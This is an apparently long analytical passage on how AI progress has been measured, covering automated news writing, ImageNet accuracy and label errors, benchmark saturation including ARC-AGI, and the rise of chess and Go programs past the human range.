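Before automation, AP staff wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter. The agency's announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, promised up to 4,400, each of 150 to 300 words. Automation began in July 2014. Within a year or so, the system was producing more than 3,000 a quarter, as White reported in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Automated Insights counted 4,700 in the first quarter of 2018, according to IR Impact's *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage* (2018).

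Output grew more than fifteenfold, but anyone could have estimated its ceiling beforehand. The United States had about 6,000 public companies, of which journalists covered roughly 350, according to Nieman Reports' *The Digital Landscape*. Each company reports its results once a quarter, so the number of companies limits the number of stories. Wordsmith's abilities grew much less than its output, though its stories gained descriptions of each business and the companies' own forecasts.

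The software was dependable within its narrow range. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm, and that the error rate was lower than when people wrote the stories, though she declined to give figures. Bad data caused most of the remaining mistakes. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven, but the data sent to Wordsmith did not reflect the split. The price had roughly doubled since January, but without an adjustment for the split, each new share appeared to be worth two-sevenths, or about 0.29, of the January price, so the story reported a 71% fall. Wordsmith had no rule for implausible results, so it didn't catch a number that anyone on the business desk would have questioned.

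Template errors are usually easy to spot. In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett published a report of a high-school football game with the blank for the winning team's mascot unfilled, as Hill recalls in *Journalists build the AI tools they actually want to use*. She dates journalism's disillusionment with artificial intelligence to that day. But the error came from the older template technology, and by then a quite different kind of program was writing articles.

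### Articles with no table behind them

Celeste LeCompte foresaw the change in a short piece in *Automation in the Newsroom*. She wrote in 2015 that a program might learn what an earnings story looks like by studying many finished stories alongside their data. Hardly anyone outside research was doing this at the time, but she thought it unwise to expect it to fail.

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Without using a template, GPT-2 continued with a complete news report, including quotations from a biologist it had invented, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI published the best of ten attempts, so the sample was somewhat better than the model's typical output.

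Its successor, GPT-3, was tested more carefully. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took the headlines and subheadings of 25 articles, averaging 215 words, from the news site Newser. Models of eight sizes each wrote an article for every headline, after seeing three other news articles as examples. The researchers selected the models' articles by program, to avoid picking the best, and made sure that none of the Newser articles had been in the training data. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of human and machine articles and judged whether each was written by a human or a machine, on a five-point scale that included "I don't know".

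To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers also tested a deliberately bad model, and the judges were right about 86% of the time. They scored 76% against the smallest of the eight ordinary models and 52% against the full GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Longer articles might be easier to judge because they offer more chances for a slip, so the researchers repeated the test with 12 Reuters articles averaging 569 words. The judges were right 88% of the time against the bad model and again 52% against GPT-3.

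These judges were ordinary readers in 2020, most of whom had probably never seen such text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) concludes from later research that readers rarely detect machine writing without cues and experience, which implies that practice helps. A more basic limitation is that the judges only had to say who wrote each article, so an article could pass with every fact wrong. The article that fooled them most often was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of answers identified it as machine-written. The split was real, but GPT-3 was given only the headline and subheading, so it invented the "two days of intense debate" in its first sentence.

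Unlike Wordsmith, which could report only what was in its table, GPT-3 could write about anything, including witnesses who did not exist and events that never happened.

### Ninety per cent of the news, and a Pulitzer

Kris Hammond, the Northwestern University computer scientist who co-founded Narrative Science, told the New York Times in 2011 that a program would win a Pulitzer Prize, the leading American journalism award, within five years (Northwestern Engineering's *Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science Featured in New York Times*). In April 2012 he estimated that computers would write more than 90% of news within 15 years (Northwestern Engineering's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012)).

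The second prediction is for 2027, and the best measurement to date is far below it. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, about 5% as wholly machine-written and 4% as a mixture.

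Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy needs independent support. Reassuringly, Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot to write with. A rival detector agreed with it on 98% of sampled articles that Pangram labelled human, but on only 78% of those it labelled AI, perhaps because the two treat mixed articles differently. The study's sample also leans towards small local papers, which use AI more. The rate of AI use was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at the rest.

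Hammond forecast a somewhat different quantity from the one Russell and colleagues measured. He expected the total amount of news to grow enormously as programs wrote about events that no journalist covers, according to the Wired article that Blackman (2012) quotes in *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* On that reading, a report of a children's baseball game that only two families see counts as news. Nobody knows how much news there is by that definition, so his forecast can't be scored fairly. Its target date is also unclear, because in 2018 the World Economic Forum's *Can you tell if this was written by a robot?* repeated the 90% figure and still put it 15 years away.

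The data-analysis company Tableau bought Narrative Science in December 2021 for its ability to explain business figures to customers (Tableau's *Bringing insights to the masses* (2021)).

The Pulitzer prediction failed, at least as Hammond meant it. No program had won by 2016, and none has won since. But programs have helped people win. Nieman Lab reported that the 2024 prize for local reporting went to a series on missing and murdered Black women in Chicago, whose reporters had built a machine-learning tool to search thousands of police misconduct files. In 2026 five winners and three finalists disclosed that they had used AI, a record, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The staff of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who won the prize for breaking news according to *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize Announcement*, used ChatGPT to translate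 an attacker's diary written in imitation Cyrillic, then had language experts check the result.

Hammond imagined the machine as the writer, but Pulitzer entrants have used it to help with research, partly because of custom. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, said that the industry now understands where AI might not be appropriate, and gave writing and editing prize entries as an example. The absence of a machine-written winner is therefore weak evidence of how well machines write.

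### Writing an article and reporting one

Programs that write match reports and earnings stories depend on reporting that people have already done. For match reports, a scorer at the ground recorded each play. For the AP's earnings stories, analysts at Zacks Investment Research read company filings and press releases and entered the numbers. The AP still watched about 300 companies more closely. Its staff always added their own reporting to stories about 80 of them, and editors reviewed the stories about the other 220 and sometimes added to them.

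Most of a reporter's work comes before the writing. Reporters have to find out that something has happened, get people to talk, check whether they are telling the truth and decide what matters. Language models can now do parts of this by searching the web and summarising what they find. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. One answer in five had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated facts. For instance, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

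The assessors worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience, and they judged the consumer versions available in mid-2025. Newer models may well do better. Still, the errors fit what Russell and colleagues found in print when they checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one unsupported or false claim in 41% of the articles labelled machine-written and 5% of those labelled human. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Part of the difference may come from the newspapers rather than the software, because a paper with few editors is more likely both to use AI and to let mistakes through.

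Automated writing progressed beyond routine news. Template software neared its limit once it covered most of the events that arrive as structured data, and then a different method took over. In the 2025 survey, weather, a natural subject for templates, had the highest rate of AI use at 28%, but the rate was also 16% for science and technology and 12% for health, where stories seldom start from structured data. GPT-3 was not built for news, and it could also translate between languages and do simple arithmetic.

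The assumption that journalism is a low level holds up well for the prose but poorly for the rest of the job. In December 2019 the media researcher Hossein Derakhshan argued in Nieman Lab's *AI can't conjure up an Errol Morris* that AI would destroy most newsroom jobs but could never replace the long narratives of a Bob Woodward, because emotion lies outside the mathematics that machine learning runs on. This argument is weak because a text can move a reader however its author produced it. Woodward's books are hard to imitate because powerful people told him things they had told nobody else. A machine that could do a reporter's whole job would need to win that sort of trust. It would also need to go to places such as a flooded factory and notice what nobody had entered in a table. Such a machine would be much closer to a human equivalent than to Wordsmith.

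## Image recognition, which flattened near human accuracy

Unlike news-writing programs, image recognition programs had a yearly score that everyone accepted. From 2010, research groups entered their programs in an annual contest built on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that internet workers had sorted under the nouns of an electronic dictionary. The contest used a thousand categories, from red foxes to letter openers, and about 1.2 million training photographs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each program then labelled 100,000 new photographs. It could give five answers for each, and the organisers counted an error only if none of them matched the official label.

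In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least a quarter of the photographs wrong. Most programs learned to classify pictures from measurements that researchers had designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, that learned directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so a detector for the edge of an ear works wherever the ear appears. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, and the next-best team's was 26.2%. By 2014 all the leading teams relied on convolutional networks.

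The winning errors below come from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014 and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) after that.

| Year | Winner | Error | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
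| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years |

### The person behind the human figure

People who compare these results with human performance usually put the human error at about 5%. That figure comes from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the thousand categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let the user choose five. Untrained people often overlooked the right category because they didn't know it was on the list, so the researchers used two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. The other annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error on that sample. If the researchers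 had tested only the second annotator, machines would have passed "human level" in 2013.

Sampling error alone makes the 5.1% uncertain by about one percentage point either way. Two people together could also do better than one. Both annotators were wrong on 2.4% of the 204 photographs they had both labelled, though that is only five photographs.

The person and the machine made different mistakes. More than a third of the better annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, in a contest that included over 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet handled the dogs well, but it missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and struggled with colour-filtered photographs.

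In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported what it called the first published result to beat the human error rate of 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not make machines better than people at recognising objects in general. Later tests support that caution. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five trained people labelled photographs under a scoring system that accepted any correct label, not just the official one. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's, and 10% higher on a newer set of photographs called ImageNetV2.

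Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, compared the same person with two newer models. The models were right on 97.8% and 98.6% of 1,000 photographs, and the person on 97.4%. On objects alone, the person still led with 99.0%, against 98.8% for the better model. Machines therefore reached human level on ImageNet in 2013, 2015, 2020 or some time after 2022, depending on the person, the scoring and the categories.

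### An S-curve that depended on the axis

In January 2017 a blogger surveyed trends in AI performance on games, images, speech and translation. ImageNet accuracy had risen sharply in 2012 and then begun to level off, and the blogger thought the curve was plausibly S-shaped. The blogger suggested that deep learning might be close to its limit in image recognition, and that this limit might well be human level.

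Any accuracy score must flatten near its maximum, so the blogger later withdrew the claim that progress was slowing and plotted the logarithm of the error instead. On that scale, the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 formed a roughly straight line, apart from the jump in 2012. The table shows why the two scales give different impressions, using an error that halves three times.

| Error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | −log₂(error) |
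|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | | 2.64 |
| 8% | 92% | 8 points | 3.64 |
| 4% | 96% | 4 points | 4.64 |
| 2% | 98% | 2 points | 5.64 |

Each halving adds 1 to the last column. If the error starts at E₀ and halves every h years, it equals E₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t years, which plots as a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

The choice of scale also affects how large AlexNet's leap looks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by raw error, four by the logarithm of the error and six by its reciprocal. All three estimates are rough because they rest on a single year of earlier progress, from 2010 to 2011.

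The correction was right about the years it covered, but the contest's last results show a slowdown even on the logarithmic scale. The winning error halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015, but between 2015 and 2017 it fell at a rate that would take three years to halve it. Progress on MNIST, an older test of handwritten digits, slowed in the same way. Its best error dropped from 0.7% or 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but had fallen only to 0.21% by the time the survey appeared.

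### Photographs with more than one right answer

A program's measured error rate can stop halving because some of the test's labels are wrong. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the program's true error falls from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Its measured error falls from about 18% to 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%. The true error halves at every step, but the measured improvement shrinks from 44% to 25%. The measured error can't fall much below 2% unless the program learns to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

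ImageNet's labels had such problems because of how people made them. The organisers searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked workers whether each picture showed it. A worker shown a feather boa and asked whether it was a quill might reasonably say yes. A picture of a desk might also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but it could have only one label. Some categories were practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

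The contest was more forgiving because it allowed five guesses per photograph. Russakovsky and colleagues reviewed the mistakes on their 1,500 photographs and attributed about five to wrong labels. They attributed another 12 of the person's errors and 24 of GoogLeNet's to photographs that contained several objects. Together, these come to between 1% and 2% of the photographs. That is only a rough guide to the lowest error a program could legitimately reach, but SENet's 2.25% was already close to it.

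After the contest, researchers mostly reported accuracy with a single guess, which makes the labels matter more. In 2020, three groups relabelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to check their models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the groups covered 20%, 40% and all of the set. In the smallest project, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), workers chose a label for each distinct object instead of approving or rejecting one proposed label. About a fifth of the photographs contained objects from more than one category.

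Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked the labels for the whole set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They collected possible labels from a range of models. When the models disagreed with the official label or each other about a photograph, five people judged each possible label. The official labels were right 90.0% of the time by the new labels. Two existing models scored 90.5%, so a program that reproduced the official labels perfectly would have done worse than either.

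Accuracy on the official labels also overstated some of the recent progress. Among the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point on the official labels brought 0.86 of a point on the new labels for the weaker half, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. The strongest models had partly learned the labellers' habits. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that chose without bias among the right answers would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

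Vasudevan and colleagues examined the 676 apparent errors that one large Google model made on 20,000 photographs, to which an earlier group had already added missing labels. A panel of five reviewers found that 298 of these errors, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official label. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and decided that the model was right.

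The other 378 errors were real. About 40% of them, such as calling lumps of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would have been obvious to a person who knew the categories. Bad labels therefore explain only part of the remaining error.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong differ widely. An earlier study cited by Vasudevan and colleagues put the share at 5.83%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators check the whole validation set and found about 12% of labels wrong. They also found that 33.3% of photographs had several valid labels and 3.8% had none. The estimates depend partly on how closely annotators look. Volkov's team first tried to label every visible object, but gave up because people disagreed about specks that they could identify only from the surroundings. Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, and Epoch AI's 2026 revision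 of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

These studies suggest that accuracy might flatten near human level on this kind of test because people write the answer key. A program that recognises images better than the labellers loses a point whenever it is right and they are wrong, so its score levels off near the rate at which careful people agree with one another, however well it would score under a better key. In a trial that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had disagreed with them, and they accepted its answer in about half the cases. Without the review, the model would have been marked wrong in all of these cases.

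### When researchers move to a harder test

A record also stops improving when people stop trying to beat it. The organisers closed the contest's classification track after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%, so the best-known ImageNet curve ends there. Some researchers forecast that much lower errors would take too much computing to be worth pursuing. But ImageNet accuracy is still the most widely reported measure in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, so neglect alone is unlikely to explain the later flattening.

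The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles released a harder version after scores on the first had risen sharply. Chollet, whom Marcus had quoted on diminishing returns in vision, published the first set in 2019, and the second followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, had verified a score of 97.5% on the first set for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

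Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that no leading AI model scored above 0.50% when the test launched. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from different harnesses, which are the programs that pass the game to a model and return its moves. The foundation's Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness, also the foundation's, produced the 99.9% using features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information a model keeps available as it works. The higher score suggests that many of the remaining failures came from how the model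 kept track of a long game, and it is more relevant to users who have the OpenAI features. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general human-level intelligence.

In March, a chart of version 3 scores would have been flat, with every model near the bottom. Six months later, one model scored near the top, at least under the more generous set-up. A forecaster could have learned little from either flat stretch about the ability of the next model.

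### Telling a finished test from a stalled technology

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones. The best models are hard to tell apart on both, but on stagnant benchmarks their scores are stuck well below the maximum. A new method may get those scores rising again. Only stagnation could be a sign that the technology has stalled, and even then the cause may be a flaw in the test.

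One study measured how closely the top models scored on each of 60 language benchmarks. Its index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. By this measure, nearly half the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but having experts select or write them helped prevent saturation.

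The figure of nearly half is less trustworthy than the finding about age, because it depends more on how the index is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 94% on 10,000 questions, their method gives an index of 0.91, which they class as very high saturation, but using all 10,000 questions gives almost zero. They found that this choice hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high on a test that every model fails.

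A better way to check whether ability has stalled is to use a related test on which models can still improve. Vasudevan and colleagues made one from 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious mistake. Most older models, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 right. Four newer models were not used to choose the photographs, and the best of them got 42 right. Those four all scored between 88% and 91% on ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

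A model with a high score can also have weaknesses that the score doesn't show. Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, a specialist image model, with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. With the corrected labels, EVA-02 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.4 only 77.6%, yet only GPT-5.4 can hold a conversation about a picture. Among photographs with a single valid label, GPT-5.4 did 9 points better than usual when the answer depended on reading text in the picture, while EfficientNetV2, another specialist, did 7 points worse than usual. EfficientNetV2 also did 10 points worse than usual on toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects, although a child who knows what a lion is can easily recognize a toy lion.

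Deep learning passed the people who set the human standard for the test on animals and plants, the categories people find hardest. This suggests that the method itself doesn't stop at human level. In the 2022 comparison, the best of the five trained people identified 95.4% of the animals and plants, and the better model identified 98.4%, even though the human score left little room for improvement. A zoologist might have done better than any of the five, so this doesn't put the model above every expert.

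## Chess and Go, which passed the human range without stopping

Chess and Go players measure skill on a scale without the fixed maximum that flattened the ImageNet curve. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, compares players through the results of their games. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

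where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points the power of ten becomes one tenth, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so a rating means something only within the pool of players who produced it. Chess programs mostly play other programs, which makes comparisons between their ratings and human ones approximate.

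### Half a century of chess programs

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The highest human rating as of 2020 was 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 800 and 2,882 as the ends of the human range. The 1984 rating below comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and the others from AI Impacts.

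| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish rating list | 3,558 | 47 |

The first figure is shaky because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. The other three come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Programs gained rating points almost as fast in the fourteen years after they passed the best human players as in the two decades before.

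IBM's Deep Blue famously beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, with the program Rybka. By that measure, programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, but only 22 of those years to go from slightly above the average player to superhuman.

These programs scored a position by features that grandmasters had helped to choose, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. They then looked ahead through millions of continuations, skipping any that could not beat a line they had already found. Their judgement of a single position could be worse than a grandmaster's, but the search more than made up for it. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of about a decade's progress to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. Both can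 keep improving a program after it reaches the level of the world champion.

The top of the human range has been rising too. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argued that AI has improved human play, so Carlsen's record may be partly due to the programs that overtook him.

### Go, from handicap games to AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Progress was then slow. In 1997, the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone handicap, according to *Where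 The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Scott Alexander, 2017).

A better search method, Monte Carlo tree search, arrived in 2006. It simulates many games from the current position, focusing on moves that have done well so far. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. He rated it at second or third amateur dan, the level of a good club player, according to the British Go Journal. In 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, beat a top-ranked professional with a handicap of only four stones, but the next year it lost an even match to a strong amateur, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

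DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep networks to tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, a feat experts had thought at least a decade away. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Grace therefore dates superhuman Go to 2017, more than thirty years after programs passed beginners.

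Some of AlphaGo's sudden lead came from hardware. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. Later versions played far better on much less, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, found when they ran a tournament between them. (A TPU is a Google chip built for neural networks.)

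| Version | Date | Rating | Chips for its networks in play | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | None |

AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above those of the best human players, according to *truth from zero* (2017). With a 1,500-point gap, the Elo formula predicts that a top human player would win about one game in 5,600, but nobody has played enough games to test this.

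### Learning without human games

The first AlphaGo began by learning to predict human experts' moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started with random play. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss.

Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows moves that look good so far, or that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its opinion of every move on the way there. The share of simulations that went through each move, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess p, so the program uses π to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z. Training then changes the network's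 weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second pulls the first guess towards what the search found, and the third discourages very large weights. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better search results to learn from.

This loop does not depend on human skill. The rules of the game determine the reward, and the program plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong and it can both win and lose at every stage of training. A human teacher would soon have lost every game, and the program would have learned very little from those games. In ImageNet, by contrast, people supplied the labels that count as correct answers.

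After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, close to the 87 wins expected from the gap in their ratings.

Silver and colleagues also ran a nearly controlled test of whether human examples hold a program back. They trained a second network of the same design to predict expert human moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. They warn that human data "may impose a ceiling". That ceiling can't be firm, though, because AlphaGo Master trained partly on human games and still beat leading professionals 60–0 online.

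Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, also applied a version of the method, called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games in parallel, so the short time understates how much computation it used. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that its network was much better at picking the lines worth examining.

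### How wide the human range is

Chess programs spent decades within the range of human ability before they surpassed it, although a well-known argument implies that machines should cross this range quickly. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the bottom, and the last two almost touching. He argued that Einstein and the idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. If this picture is right, a machine that matches a dull person will surpass Einstein very soon afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein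 should be far off to the right.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, counted about four decades for machines to cross the human range in chess and two in backgammon in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015). In 2020 her group published more careful measurements, including *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), which covers a video game of war and resource management.

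| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The evidence for the starting dates is weak. The date for draughts rests partly on a story that a demonstration to IBM's shareholders raised the share price by fifteen points, from which AI Impacts infers that the program played at least as well as a beginner. The StarCraft result depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can. But no plausible correction would reduce the times in the first four rows from decades to months.

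Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, also attacks the reasoning behind the prediction. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's repair would make the slow cars fast. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to crawl still has to invent the rocket, so the resemblance between the slow and fast cars is no reason to expect the new car to speed up soon. Harmful mutations may likewise leave some people with a faulty copy of a very good design. In the extreme case, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet no one expected imminent progress when AI became more capable than a dead person.

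This defeats the argument that machines will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It doesn't show that the crossing must be slow, and Grace accepts that variation among humans reveals very little about engineering effort either way. Evidence for a slow crossing has to come from the historical record.

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he then considered several ways to reconcile the two. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

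Another possibility is that the brain has the wrong hardware for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose expensive gaming computer will run nothing but Minecraft, so she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, the worst players may be about as bad as possible, and the human range would be wide because it starts near zero. This explanation predicts that machines will cross the human range quickly on tasks the brain evolved to do. They took three years on ImageNet, which fits the prediction. Alexander pointed out that driving does not fit, since driverless cars in 2017 seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

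Or machines might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that only the average falls in the human range. Driverless cars had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice. Even after Deep Blue's victory, people could beat chess programs by steering the game towards positions the programs handled badly. Alexander was still surprised that the average fell in the human range so often. A reader gave what is probably the best reply, which is that people stage contests with machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, and arithmetic seldom appears in lists like the one above. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* explains that chess suits a long contest because it mixes judgement, where people are strong, with search, where computers are strong.

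Alexander's last explanation was that the human range really is enormous. He tried a measure that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Nobody has a reason to prefer either method, so there is no agreed unit for calling the human range "tiny" or "enormous". Forecasters can at least measure it in years of research.

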